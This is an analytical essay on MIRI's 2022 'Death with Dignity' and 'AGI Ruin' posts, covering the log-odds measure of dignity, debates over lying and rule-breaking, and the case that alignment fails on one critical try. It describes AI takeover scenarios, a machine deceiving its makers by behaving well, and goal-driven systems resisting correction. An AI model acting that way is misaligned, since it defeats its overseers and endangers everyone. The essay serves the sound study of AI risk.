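# MIRI's 2022 "death with dignity" posts: were they an admission of strategic failure?

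## MIRI before 2022 and the posts in question

In 2022 the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American nonprofit, published a series of essays on artificial intelligence (AI). They wrote that researchers would almost certainly not learn to make very capable AI systems safe before somebody built one, and that everyone would probably die as a result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, posted the best known of these essays around 1 April, titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". MIRI had worked on the problem for longer than any other organisation, and some readers took the essays as an admission that its efforts had failed. How accurate that reading is depends partly on what MIRI had been trying to do and how much its leaders had already conceded before 2022.

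### MIRI, alignment and the audience

Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, under the name Singularity Institute. By MIRI's own account, the founders wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. When Yudkowsky looked into that assumption, he decided it was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he called "the Friendly AI problem", now usually called alignment. In 2022 he led MIRI with Nate Soares, its executive director and also a researcher.

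Alignment means getting a powerful AI system to pursue what its makers intend. MIRI worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, and any more capable systems that follow it. Some people use the word alignment for very ambitious aims, but Yudkowsky set a far lower bar in *AGI Ruin*, his June 2022 list of reasons for expecting disaster. He wrote that he would settle for an AGI that could carry out one decisive feat of engineering with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people: "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". He expected people to solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he did not expect them to meet even this low bar in the time they had, on a first attempt that they could not repeat.

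Most of the essays' first readers came from two overlapping communities. LessWrong is a discussion website whose members, often called rationalists, gathered around Yudkowsky's writing on reasoning and AI risk. MIRI built this community deliberately, and such work was its main activity from about 2006 to 2012. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and argument. In these years it supplied most of the money for AI safety research, and MIRI depended on it heavily. *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), MIRI's end-of-year report, puts the year's spending at slightly above $7.4 million and lists roughly $6.4 million in support, of which $4.38 million came from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation close to effective altruism. So when MIRI's leaders announced publicly that they expected to lose, they were talking to their funders and to people whom Yudkowsky's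 writing had drawn into the subject.

### The plan up to 2020

From 2013 MIRI concentrated on a research programme it called Agent Foundations, and on helping the young alignment field outside MIRI get off to a good start. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The standard mathematics of agents makes assumptions that don't hold for real machines, for example that the agent is separate from its environment, with a fixed channel between the two, or that the true state of the world is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Two projects that MIRI highlighted in 2020 address these assumptions. Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" treat the boundary between agent and world as something to derive instead of assuming it, and Vanessa Kosoy's "infra-Bayesianism", developed with Alex Appel, describes how to reason when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis one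 has. MIRI's aim was to become less confused about what a capable reasoner is before anyone had to build a safe one, and nobody there expected to apply such theorems directly to a finished AI.

In 2017 MIRI explained how its research was supposed to help, in a summary that Rob Bensinger, a MIRI staff member, later quoted in the comments under Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). MIRI reasoned backwards from a good outcome. It thought that for the long-run future to go well, humanity would need a stable period in which to work out what it wants without a deadline. Somebody would first have to end the years of acute danger, in which one careless project could kill everyone. MIRI thought the most likely tool for that was an early AGI with only the capabilities needed for a small set of concrete scientific and engineering tasks, because each extra capability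 would make alignment harder. The project building it would need a large enough lead over its rivals to spend substantial time on safety, and its developers would need to know what every part of their system was computing and why. MIRI did not expect most kinds of AGI to be alignable after the fact without delays of several years, so the developers would have to choose an understandable kind from the start. MIRI focused its own research on this last step, where better theory might make the right choice easier.

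Much of this chain was outside MIRI's control. Yudkowsky had drafted *Six Dimensions* in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked him what a good AGI project would look like. His answer included trustworthy leadership, the ability to keep results secret, security against spies, and at least one senior person who deeply understood how alignment could go wrong. He complained that a researcher who wanted to contribute to the common good had "literally zero projects" to join. MIRI therefore had to finish its theory in time, and a group fit to use it then had to be in the lead. Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known thinker, already believed in 2017 that no such group existed.

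The same year, MIRI changed what it was working on. Modern AI systems are made by gradient descent, which adjusts a huge collection of numbers step by step until the system's outputs score well. The resulting systems work, but nobody can read their internal workings. With its new research directions, MIRI tried to find other foundations on which people could build a capable AI whose thinking would be transparent by design. MIRI described 2017 as a transitional year, with much more hands-on programming than before, and 2018 as a year of growth. It kept most of the work secret by default, though outsiders learned that it existed and roughly what it was for. In December 2019, MIRI reported "steady progress" but said it was disappointed with the concrete results.

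### December 2020: "largely failed"

A year later MIRI stopped treating this research as its main hope. In the December 2020 update, Soares wrote that the project "has, at this point, largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He was referring only to the directions begun in 2017, and Agent Foundations work continued at a smaller scale. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the underlying theory. Some staff stayed to try to rescue the project, while others moved to different experiments or left.

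Soares gave up partly because the work was moving too slowly. He saw the whole field as working under a deadline, the arrival of AGI, which makes it reasonable to drop a line of research that moves too slowly and look for another. He wrote that he was uncertain why the work had gone badly. The cause might have been MIRI's own implementation, the inherent difficulty of the domain, or flaws in the theory.

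That uncertainty affects how to read what came later. A strategic failure, in the ordinary sense, means missing a goal because one chose the wrong plan when a better one was available. If the domain was simply too hard, perhaps nobody could have succeeded. Bad implementation would be MIRI's fault, but a fault of execution. Only a flawed theory would suggest that MIRI chose the wrong plan, and even then one would have to show that a better one was available, which MIRI denied in the same document. Its leaders wrote that losing faith in their own approach had not made them less pessimistic about other people's, and that their next directions would probably not resemble what was popular elsewhere. Outsiders could hardly check any of this, because most of the work was unpublished.

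MIRI described itself as "regrouping". It floated several possibilities, among them housing a more varied set of research approaches or committing to an entirely new one, and promised to say more when its plans had solidified. No such plan appeared in the next two years. According to MIRI (2024), it scaled back its ambitions for alignment research in 2021 and 2022 while it reconsidered its strategy. It looked for better ideas, gave modest support to its older programmes, argued with other researchers and wrote up its background views. (The eventual replacement, a turn to policy and public communication, came in 2023.)

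### What Yudkowsky was already saying in 2021

In early September 2021 Yudkowsky held an online question session with invited guests, and MIRI (2021) posted an edited transcript on 11 November. The guests wrote anonymously, so that neither he nor MIRI would know who asked what. One of them began by asking how he would reassign the researchers within their influence if he were dictator.

Yudkowsky answered that the first reply that came to mind was "I don't know." He thought the situation looked "incredibly grim" and saw no way out of it "through hard work alone". He said people could hope for a miracle, meaning a surprise that broke some part of his model in a helpful direction, and could prepare for it without knowing what it would be. Preparing probably looked like "Trying to die with more dignity on the mainline", where the mainline was the course of events he expected. He thought people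 on course for a more dignified death would be better placed to use a miracle if one occurred. The phrase and the core of the reasoning were therefore public almost five months before the April post, which appeared on April Fools' Day.

Another guest asked whether the trouble was mainly technical or mainly social, and Yudkowsky replied that it was technical. If a careful group built AGI first, it could save the world only by doing something powerful enough to stop the next group, which he expected three months to two years later. He thought aligning a system that powerful was too hard to do in that time. The guest objected that this sounded like a failure of coordination, since all of humanity could in principle agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky did not really dispute the logic, but he thought such an agreement so unlikely that, given any plausible level of cooperation, the remaining problem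 was technical. He was also unenthusiastic about a suggestion that campaigners stir up public fear of AI research, which he expected to bring only a short delay, lose a lot of goodwill and perhaps push governments into a race.

He was harsher about the alignment field. He said people liked projects that they knew would succeed and yield a publishable paper, which ruled out real research from the start. He made exceptions for a few, including Paul Christiano, who was at least trying to have foundational ideas (though "they're all wrong"), and Chris Olah, who was trying to read the inner workings of neural networks but would, in his view, get too little done too late. He also credited various people who had worked for MIRI with some useful notions "here and there". He considered the rest of the field's work "mostly fake or pointless or predictable", and he doubted that more money would help,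 since it mostly bought more of the same. This was a severe judgement on others when his own programme had just failed, but he did not claim to have a better one. He asked what other people were supposed to do about alignment when he was not sure what to try himself.

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who took part in the discussion under his own name, agreed with most of Yudkowsky's specific points but was much more optimistic. He proposed never deploying a system without a mathematical proof that its behaviour stayed within safe limits. Yudkowsky answered that the properties that could be proved about vast arrays of unreadable numbers had nothing to do with whether the system was trying to harm anyone. In a preface to the transcript, he credited Andrew Critch, another researcher, with reminding him that pessimism about coordination between AI developers can be self-fulfilling, because people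 who think cooperation is impossible will not attempt it. Yudkowsky thought at least some leading figures at DeepMind and Anthropic, two of the main AI companies, would rather coordinate than destroy the world.

Longer arguments with people who disagreed followed in the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations, which began with a debate between Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky. Ngo worked at OpenAI soon afterwards. MIRI also lists Christiano, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as participants. The last log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022), came out on 2 March 2022, a month before the dignity post.

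### The texts of 2022

The essays at issue appeared within a few months of each other:

- **Around 1 April:** "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" (the dignity post), in which Yudkowsky urged readers to aim at a slightly more dignified failure.
- **30 May:** *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, Yudkowsky's 2017 account of what a good AGI project would need.
- **5 June:** Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) (the List), with 43 reasons for expecting disaster.
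- **Mid-2022:** Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), on a "sharp left turn" at which an AI's abilities carry over to new domains and its alignment does not.
- **Mid-2022, the next in Soares's series:** "On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge", in which Soares went through current research proposals and explained why he thought they neglected that problem.

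MIRI had failed for years to produce a version of *Six Dimensions* it was happy with, and eventually published the draft nearly unchanged. When a reader asked about the timing, Bensinger replied under Yudkowsky's post that MIRI had become less sure of the best path and had come to think that candid conversation in the wider community improved the odds. Yudkowsky and Soares also had more time to write because they were no longer concentrating on alignment research themselves. Bensinger said readers should be "discouraged" by that change, because the two men felt that their past research had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to replace it.

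The dignity post's title announces a MIRI strategy, but MIRI (2022) did not include the post in its collection of 23 alignment write-ups from that year, which starts with *Six Dimensions* and the List. It would be rash to treat every line of the post as the institute's official position, but what Soares had written in 2020 and what Bensinger was writing in the comments that spring suggest that it reflected more than one man's mood.

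By the summer of 2022, MIRI's leaders clearly thought they were losing. Whether they also admitted a strategic failure is harder to say, because a person can report a defeat without conceding that any other plan would have won. If they did admit one, they could have meant MIRI's own failure, the alignment field's, or the wider world's failure to seriously try.

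## What "dying with dignity" meant

In the dignity post, Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of surviving AGI so low that doubling it would only take it "from 0% to 0%", and people find it hard to keep working for a change like that. He suggested that they stop pinning their hopes on survival and instead try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. But he still defined dignity in terms of survival, so that a project earns it by raising humanity's log odds of surviving. On that measure, doubling a tiny chance counts as much as a large improvement to a moderate one.

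Yudkowsky's main example was Chris Olah's research on the inner workings of neural networks. He expected that, at its current pace, this work would at best let someone at DeepMind warn the managers that a system might be planning to deceive them. The managers would ask what to do and hear that nobody knew. Because the warning was uncertain and rivals were close behind, they would carry on, and everyone would die. He still preferred this outcome to one where researchers tried hard to produce a warning but failed because the newest system had a slightly different format, and he preferred that to one where nobody had tried. He thought it would be better still if DeepMind and Anthropic understood the danger and held back, though he expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy the world about a year later.

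Yudkowsky thought these worlds were worth ranking, even if everyone dies in all of them, because a miracle might still occur, as he had also said in 2021. People would need good warning tools and some understanding of the danger to make use of it. He allowed that with enough dignity "maybe we won't die at all", but told readers not to set their hearts on it. He wanted them to take satisfaction in something they could achieve, and promised a hundred points of personal dignity to anyone who earned humanity one point.

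The phrase did not mean giving up. When an imagined reader asked whether it meant accepting death and abandoning a hopeless battle, Yudkowsky replied that this would hardly raise the log odds of survival. But he also used "dignity" in its ordinary sense when he wrote about what would look better on humanity's tombstone, and people can look good without improving anyone's chances. One commenter objected that dignity exists only in human minds and would disappear with them. That is a fair objection to the tombstone remark, but not to the definition based on log odds. Others accepted the definition but disliked the mood. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish granted the log-odds goal for the sake of argument but doubted that this mindset would serve it.

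### Counting in bits

If an event has probability p, its odds are p divided by 1 − p. A chance of 20% means odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or one to four. The log odds are the logarithm of that ratio, and with base 2 the unit is the bit:

log odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

An even chance has log odds of zero, smaller chances have negative log odds, and each added bit doubles the odds. At very low probabilities, doubling the odds nearly doubles the probability, so going from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one bit. Going from 50% to 60% raises the odds from 1 to 1.5, which adds only about 0.58 bits. Yet it raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, a hundred times as much as the first increase.

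| Chance of survival | Log odds in bits | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −9.96 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | −6.63 | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 10% | −3.17 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 3.17 | 94.7% | 4.7 |

The chance of survival, plotted against log odds, forms an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Yudkowsky called it the logistic success curve and placed humanity far down the flat lower end. Ten projects worth one bit each, with each bit doubling the odds, would raise a 0.1% chance to slightly over 50%, so he could say that enough dignity would amount to not dying. He expected only a handful of such projects, and enough bad news to more than cancel their gains.

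Yudkowsky's "0%" must be rounded, because a chance of exactly zero has no finite log odds and doubling it leaves it at zero. Readers asked in the comments whether he meant something like one in a thousand or one in a hundred million, which would imply very different numbers of missing bits. Bensinger, his colleague at MIRI, said he would be shocked if Yudkowsky's figure were as low as one in a billion. He did not find one in 100,000 unbelievable as Yudkowsky's estimate, though his own was much higher.

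The unit proved useful even to people who rejected the pessimism. Paul Christiano disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked most of its wording, but he liked valuing work by log odds, because people with very different expectations could then agree about how much a result had helped. He imagined a major success in alignment research that might lower his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. The first change halves the risk and the second removes only about 1% of it, but measured in log odds of survival the gains are similar, at about 1.17 and 1.01 bits. The two would nearly agree about the value of the result while disagreeing about how far there is still to go. Another commenter compared the problem to picking a combination lock in the dark, where learning the first digit is 3.32 bits of progress whether the lock has three dials or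 ten.

Thomas Kwa, another commenter, sketched a model in which this holds exactly. Suppose alignment succeeds if the quality of research exceeds some unknown threshold T, and quality follows a bell-shaped logistic distribution with average m and spread s. The log odds of success, using natural logarithms, are then (m − T)/s. Work that raises the average by a given amount adds the same number of bits wherever the threshold lies. The model depends on a convenient choice of distribution, but it shows why an optimist and a pessimist might reasonably give a project the same score.

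### Where bits and survival come apart

Someone certain of the starting odds will choose the same project whether they score projects by probability or by log odds, because the project that raises the chance of survival most also raises the log odds most. The two scores can favor different projects when people are unsure how bad things are and average the gain in log odds over the possibilities.

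This example uses invented numbers and is not from the post. A funder thinks there is a 90% chance that the situation is grim, with survival at 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it is hopeful, with survival at 50%. She can fund one of two projects. A theory project would double the chance of survival in the grim situation, from 0.1% to 0.2%. A safety-testing project would raise the chance of survival in the hopeful situation from 50% to 60%. Neither project would have any effect in the other situation.

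- **Expected bits:** the theory project earns 0.9 × 1.00, or about 0.90 bits. The testing project earns 0.1 × 0.58, or about 0.06.
- **Expected chance of survival:** the theory project adds 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09 percentage points. The testing project adds 0.1 × 10, or one whole point.

If she maximises expected bits, she funds the theory project, which gains about fifteen times as many as the testing project. If she maximises her expected chance of survival, she funds the testing project, which raises that chance about eleven times as much. With these projects, the two aims conflict whenever she gives the hopeful situation a probability between about 1% and 63%, as most people who are unsure would. She can avoid the conflict by combining her estimates into one overall chance of survival before taking the logarithm. That chance starts at 5.09%, and the testing project then adds 0.27 bits, compared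 with 0.03 for the theory project.

A commenter under the post had found the same fault in a different way, by comparing a flat 0.5% chance of survival with a coin toss between 0.1% and 1%. The coin toss gives a better average chance, 0.55%. But averaging the log odds of its two outcomes gives about −8.3 bits, worse than the −7.6 bits of the flat chance. The ranking therefore depends on whether one calculates the log odds before or after the coin lands. That breaks John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard axioms of rational choice. It could also lead people to avoid learning how bad things are, because at low chances a spread in their estimates lowers the average log odds.

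Yudkowsky replied by comparing the situation to that of a gambler who expects to make many more bets and so stakes only a fraction of her money each time. She refuses a bet with a 51% chance of doubling everything and a 49% chance of ruin, although it is favorable on average, because ruin would shut her out of every later bet. In the same way, he wrote, people at the low end of the curve should collect log odds in the short term, while in the long term "you play for absolute probabilities". The commenter objected that anyone who expects to keep gaining log odds should already have raised their estimate, since a sound estimate includes expected progress. But the commenter accepted the rule as a practical guide for finding improvements step by step, much as programmers reward a game-playing program for clearing levels when they want it to finish the game.

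That exchange shows that Yudkowsky offered dignity as a short-range substitute for the chance of survival, for people confident that they are in the basement, and not as the thing that ultimately matters. He didn't use it to decide how hard to work himself. He wrote that he had fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when survival seemed to be around 50%, because the curve was steeper there, and that he was now trying a little less hard. A small fraction of a bit raises the chance of survival about 250 times as much near 50% as it does at 0.1%. That is a good reason to save effort for the steep part if the goal is survival, but someone who cared only about bits would work equally hard anywhere on the curve.

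Christiano thought survival more likely than not, and for someone with that expectation the basement rule is little help in choosing between projects. It was useful to him as a common unit for talking to people who expected to die.

### Acting as if a lucky assumption were true

Much of the post consists of imagined questions and answers about how to behave when things look hopeless. One questioner has a clever scheme for saving the world and acknowledges strong arguments that it cannot work. The questioner asks why they shouldn't act as if those arguments were wrong, since everyone will die anyway if they are right.

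Yudkowsky thought this was a way of leaving an uncomfortable reality for a more pleasant one, and that people rarely do it only once. They meet another unwelcome fact, assume that away too, and do not keep count. Three independent assumptions with a 10% chance each are all true together with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. A plan built on all three can therefore add at most a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of survival, even if it is certain to work wherever the assumptions hold. (If the assumptions tend to come true together, the damage is smaller. With the later two at 50% each once the first is true, 2.5% remains.)

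He also thought people misjudge the schemes themselves. Unforeseen trouble is normal in alignment, as it is in rocketry or computer security. If a plan in such a field looked certain to succeed even to him, he would give it perhaps a 50% chance in practice, and if it looked 40% likely to someone, he would give it no chance. He also thought that schemes people defend by saying everyone is doomed otherwise tend to do harm and draw money and talent away from more realistic work.

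The best reply, which Yudkowsky has his questioner make, relies on expected utility, the sum of each outcome's value weighted by its probability. Let X be the lucky assumption. An action's expected utility is its value if X is true times the probability that X is true, plus its value if X is false times the probability that X is false. If everybody dies whenever X is false, whatever anyone does, the second term is the same for every action and doesn't affect the comparison. One should then choose exactly as if X were true, however improbable X is.

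The algebra is sound, and Yudkowsky more or less conceded it when he wrote that such an argument would entitle a person to one improbable assumption, ever. But he denied that everything is lost when X is false. The problem might also turn out easier in some way nobody has named, and then it would matter a great deal whether people had used up their money, reputations and judgement on X. So the dispute is a factual one about how likely the different surprises are. Betting on one is reasonable if it is much likelier than all the others combined. If there are many possible surprises, none of them likely, betting everything on one throws away most of the remaining hope.

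An MIT student commented that he and two friends had been choosing careers, and that the post had convinced two of them not to work on AI or alignment. They reasoned that if Yudkowsky was right, their efforts were hopeless, so their only hope was that he was wrong and either the problem was easy or the field was somewhat ridiculous. Christiano replied that assuming the alignment problem away was an extreme instance of the behaviour Yudkowsky was criticising. He added that many people in the field thought Yudkowsky wildly overconfident, but that Yudkowsky being wrong about something would not make the field ridiculous or the problem easy.

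### Preparing for a miracle nobody can name

Yudkowsky advised people to keep working on the world as it appears to be. He expected his model to be wrong in many places, since AGI was unexplored territory. Most errors would make things worse, just as an engineer's misunderstanding of rocketry is more likely to make a prototype blow up early than to let it land on target with half the fuel. But a few errors might help, and he thought that the worlds in which people survive were mostly ones where they had faced their poor chances honestly and worked to improve them, which gave them the resources and sanity to use a piece of luck when it came.

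This is hard to turn into a list of things to do. If events will probably end in death, work matters only to the extent that it would help in some less likely scenario, and which work would help depends on the scenario. If current training methods turn out to be easier to align than MIRI believed, it will help to have careful people inside the leading companies. If governments turn out to be able to cooperate, it will help to have draft laws and trusted advisers ready. One reader asked how a dignified strategy differs from a clever scheme. In an answer Yudkowsky endorsed, Bensinger said that people should prefer ideas that already seem likely to work or that would work in a wide range of situations. Failing that, he said, an idea should need no more than one miracle, and an unusually likely one.

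That makes the difference one of degree. Preparing for the unnamed miracle is also a bet that the model is wrong, but it covers more of the ways the model could be wrong. A reader who thought serious attempts at regulation had a better than even chance of stopping AGI could claim to be following the advice, though Yudkowsky would have said that the reader had simply assumed the hard part was solved.

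In practice, Yudkowsky tolerated proposals that relied on a lucky assumption when being wrong about it would do little harm. One commenter suggested investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce more scientists of exceptional ability, in case AGI took long enough for them to grow up. Yudkowsky did not expect there to be that much time, but he answered, "Sure, why not. Sounds dignified to me." Of enhancing human intelligence more generally, he wrote that there would probably not be time but that he favoured starting anyway. He was much less friendly to long shots that might "explode when the passes fail" and ruin the worlds that still had hope in them.

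### Lying to keep people calm

Another questioner asked whether to tell the public that all is well, which would keep people calm and help the liars' side raise more money from supporters who believed there was hope. Yudkowsky rejected this, arguing that good people who lie can no longer coordinate with others or among themselves. If an unexpected hope appeared, somebody would have to persuade many people to act on it quickly, and those people would have no reason to believe a group that had deceived them for years. He also opposed public wailing, because it would teach onlookers to associate belief in doom with people who cannot control themselves.

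He had written that lying would make the words of good people "meaningless as information-theoretic signals", and a commenter, Pablo Repetto, pointed out that information theory does not support so strong a claim. Repetto was right about the mathematics. If a listener starts at fifty-fifty on a yes-or-no question, a speaker who always answers truthfully conveys one bit, while one who lies at random a tenth of the time still conveys about 0.53 bits, or about half as much. Repetto added that people often fail to notice lies, and that nobody refuses to do business with a man because he misled his child about the death of the family dog.

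But the lies under discussion are not random. Suppose a research group says "there is hope" when there is hope and also says it when there is none, in order to keep people calm. That sentence conveys zero bits about whether there is hope, however honest the group is about everything else. Another commenter, Alex Vermillion, similarly argued that once people know somebody will lie when the stakes are high enough, they cannot trust him in those cases, and that for Yudkowsky the stakes were always that high.

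A better objection is that a person can avoid both lying and bluntness. One can decline to give a probability, or choose a gentler time and audience. Yudkowsky's reply was that he had tried for years to avoid panicking people and it had not particularly worked. With no promising plans left, there was nothing for a panic to disrupt. That is a judgement about his own position in 2022, and somebody who still had a plan could accept everything he wrote about lying and keep quiet anyway. (Some readers also thought his closing pretence that it was all an April Fools' joke sat badly with the advice.)

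### Breaking the rules for a small gain

The same reasoning raises a more dangerous question, which is whether any ethical rules are still worth keeping if everyone is about to die. Yudkowsky allowed that there might be something to argue about if breaking a rule would actually save the world, but he claimed that no such opportunity exists. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure", he wrote. He argued that the drastic schemes that occur to desperate people will fail, so anyone who carries one out has done wrong and dies anyway.

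Yudkowsky used the example of robbing a bank to help the poor to show how people go wrong when they judge actions by their results. Some people immediately count the chance of getting caught, the loss of trust, and what would happen if everyone with a good cause did the same as consequences. They can safely judge actions by their results. Others notice only the money reaching the poor and treat the rest as objections to judging by results at all. Yudkowsky advised this second group to give up expected-utility reasoning and rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong.

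A commenter called rank-biserial disputed this at length. He asked about desperate measures that people had previously dismissed as too risky, arguing that "a cornered rat should always fight". His suggestions included widespread propaganda, a halt to the world's supply of computer chips, and sanctions against researchers who made AI more capable. Yudkowsky asked whether these measures would succeed and, if so, save the world. The commenter said they would buy time in which a miracle might happen, and admitted that the odds were low. Yudkowsky answered that the plan, then, was to do the bad thing and almost certainly have everybody die even if it worked. He told the commenter to step back and not to damage the reputations of people who were gathering resources and watching for a real opening.

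Rank-biserial did not change his position. He wrote that only outcomes count, however hard people try, and that he would break ethical rules to raise the chance of success by about one in 100,000.

Yudkowsky's own unit of dignity gives this position some support. If the chance of survival starts at 0.1%, an extra 1-in-100,000 chance is worth about 0.014 bits. If it starts at 50%, the same gain is worth about 0.00006 bits. The worse the odds, the more dignity a tiny improvement earns, so the definition does not rule out a small gain achieved by unethical means. Anyone who rejects the position has to argue that the gain is not real.

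Another commenter defended that claim, writing that people's judgements about effects of this size are usually wrong and often have the wrong sign. For example, suppose a deception would add one in 100,000 to the chance of survival but carries a 1% risk of exposure, and exposure would wreck an honest effort that adds a tenth of a percentage point to that chance. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which cancels the gain. Nobody can estimate the risk of exposure precisely enough to know whether such a plan would help or hurt. People will also tend to choose schemes whose benefits they have overestimated, because they choose the ones that look best to them.

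A commenter called jbash made a sharper objection than rank-biserial's. He suspected that people who bring up secondary effects are often just uncomfortable with breaking a rule. In his view, they search for side effects until they find enough to forbid the action, then stop looking and still call themselves consequentialists. This suspicion is hard to dismiss, because the side effects that would condemn a scheme are mostly ones that nobody can measure. But a desperate person can stop looking just as early, once the scheme seems justified. If neither side can add up the effects, a general presumption against drastic acts is the more cautious choice. *MIRI’s Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds*, a short sympathetic restatement, takes roughly this position, advising readers to avoid actions far outside the normal range that look bad to many people.

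Yudkowsky's version gives weaker protection than a presumption of that kind, because it depends on his pessimism. He described himself as relatively safe to be around when everything looked likely to fail, because no extreme act would then seem worthwhile to him, and he expressly declined to promise to play nice. By the same reasoning, someone who shares his ethics but believes that one drastic plan would work has lost the main reason for restraint. When his imagined questioner remarked that some of his admirers did not seem safe to be around, he answered that he had failed to teach them whatever he knew, and that with hindsight he would have warned them not to try.

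## Why the posts said alignment would not be solved in time

The dignity post took humanity's poor odds as given. Yudkowsky set out his reasons two months later in the List. He had tried and failed several times to write an orderly account, and he called the result "a poorly organized list of individual rants". Its last seven items are about the failings of the people working on the problem. The first 36 are about the problem itself, and they overlap enough to reduce to about six premises. People get one try that counts, and they have little time. They need a very powerful system, because a weak one will not stop other builders. Good behaviour learned in safe conditions will not carry over to dangerous ones. Machines that pursue goals resist correction. No inspection can show in advance whether a system is safe.

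Yudkowsky expected his readers to know two older ideas. Orthogonality is the claim that a mind of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal, so a very intelligent machine may not be kind. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give a machine reason to keep running and acquire resources, because both help it achieve the goal. If both claims are true, a capable system whose goal leaves people out has a reason to displace them, even if nobody built it with malice.

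Yudkowsky set the bar for success very low, counting alignment as solved if anyone survived. He did not require a mathematical proof of safety or a machine that shares every human value. He thought a team that could get the risk of killing everyone below near-certainty could probably get it under 5% with slightly more effort, so almost all of the difficulty lay in getting any real chance of survivors.

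Yudkowsky also denied that the problem was impossible. If a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work in practice, he thought people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. He compared this to the history of the activation function, a component of neural networks. For decades most researchers used a complicated and fragile one, until they learned that a simple rule (keep a number if it is positive, otherwise replace it with zero) works much better. He expected that people would have to build the first AGI with the fragile ideas of their own day. Soares was irritated by readers who thought he considered alignment extraordinarily hard on a technical level. In *A central AI alignment problem* he called it a normal problem of mastering a scientific field.

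Two detailed responses came out that summer. Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, listed 19 agreements and 27 disagreements in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He gave no supporting argument for most of the disagreements. In August Victoria Krakovna posted *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), in which eight members of the team rated each item on the List, speaking for themselves and not for the company. They often agreed with an item as worded but not with how much danger it implied, so their agreement supports Yudkowsky less than it appears to.

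### One try that counts

People usually learn to build difficult things by building them badly first. Yudkowsky thought this would stop working at some level of machine ability. He didn't think machine ability would naturally stop at human level, and pointed to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. He thought a system far enough above people could kill everyone without an army. In his usual example, it orders proteins by email and gets an unsuspecting person to mix them, which produces microscopic machinery that eventually kills everyone at the same moment. The first critical try is the first time anyone runs a system that could do something on this scale. If that system is badly aligned, nobody will be left to correct the mistake, and Yudkowsky wrote in the List that practically all of the real lethality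 comes from not being able to try again.

An invented example shows how much the number of tries matters. Suppose a safe design has to get ten separate things right, and its builders have an 80% chance on each. Their chance of getting all ten right on the first try is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With twenty independent tries, their chance of succeeding at least once would be about 90%.

Christiano agreed that the first critical try has to succeed. He thought Yudkowsky often shifted from that claim to the different claim that people can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. In his view they can learn a lot. Researchers already had toy models of alignment failures, standards for understanding networks that they could not yet meet, and theoretical questions they could not yet answer. If such practice raised the builders' chance on each of the ten things from 80% to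 98%, they would succeed on the first try about 82% of the time. Christiano conceded that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to use what researchers learn. He concluded that a single try makes the institutional problem vastly harder but the scientific one only somewhat harder.

The DeepMind respondents who commented on this item mostly agreed with it, though two called it misleading for Christiano's reason. Another pointed out that if "dangerous" just means that failure causes extinction, the claim is true by definition.

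Yudkowsky had granted in the same item that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but he doubted whether it would be about the right problems. His example was a machine that deliberately behaves well to fool its makers. If we know nothing else, we might guess that this problem appears about midway through the series of alignment problems that emerge as machines improve, so about half of them would first appear after machines had begun to hide their faults. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones and find solutions that still worked when the problems arose outside it.

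Christiano replied that researchers can study deception in advance too, and that the counting argument does not change the overall odds. Failing to solve deception would already be fatal, he argued, and solving it would let researchers see the later problems and work on them. This is a good answer, although it depends heavily on solving deception early and completely. One commenter on his post took a position in between, suggesting that practice might prevent the embarrassing failures while systems powerful enough to kill everyone still occasionally produced fatal surprises. Survival would then depend on how long people had to operate such systems before they had a full solution.

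### Two years before the next builder

Yudkowsky argued in the List that a careful group could not take as long as it liked, because other groups would also become able to build AGI. GPUs, the chips used to train AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better methods. He wrote that two years after the leading group became able to destroy the world, five more would be able to, and that weaker and weaker groups would follow. If all the large companies held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide. (MIRI later campaigned for a worldwide halt.) Yudkowsky gave no calculation for the two years, and in 2021 he had put the gap at three months to two years.

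He also thought it useless to build only weak, safe systems. A sponge is very safe, he wrote, but owning one does not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He thought people faced a deadline and had only one try, with no safe retries, and that either restriction alone would be a terrible threat to humanity.

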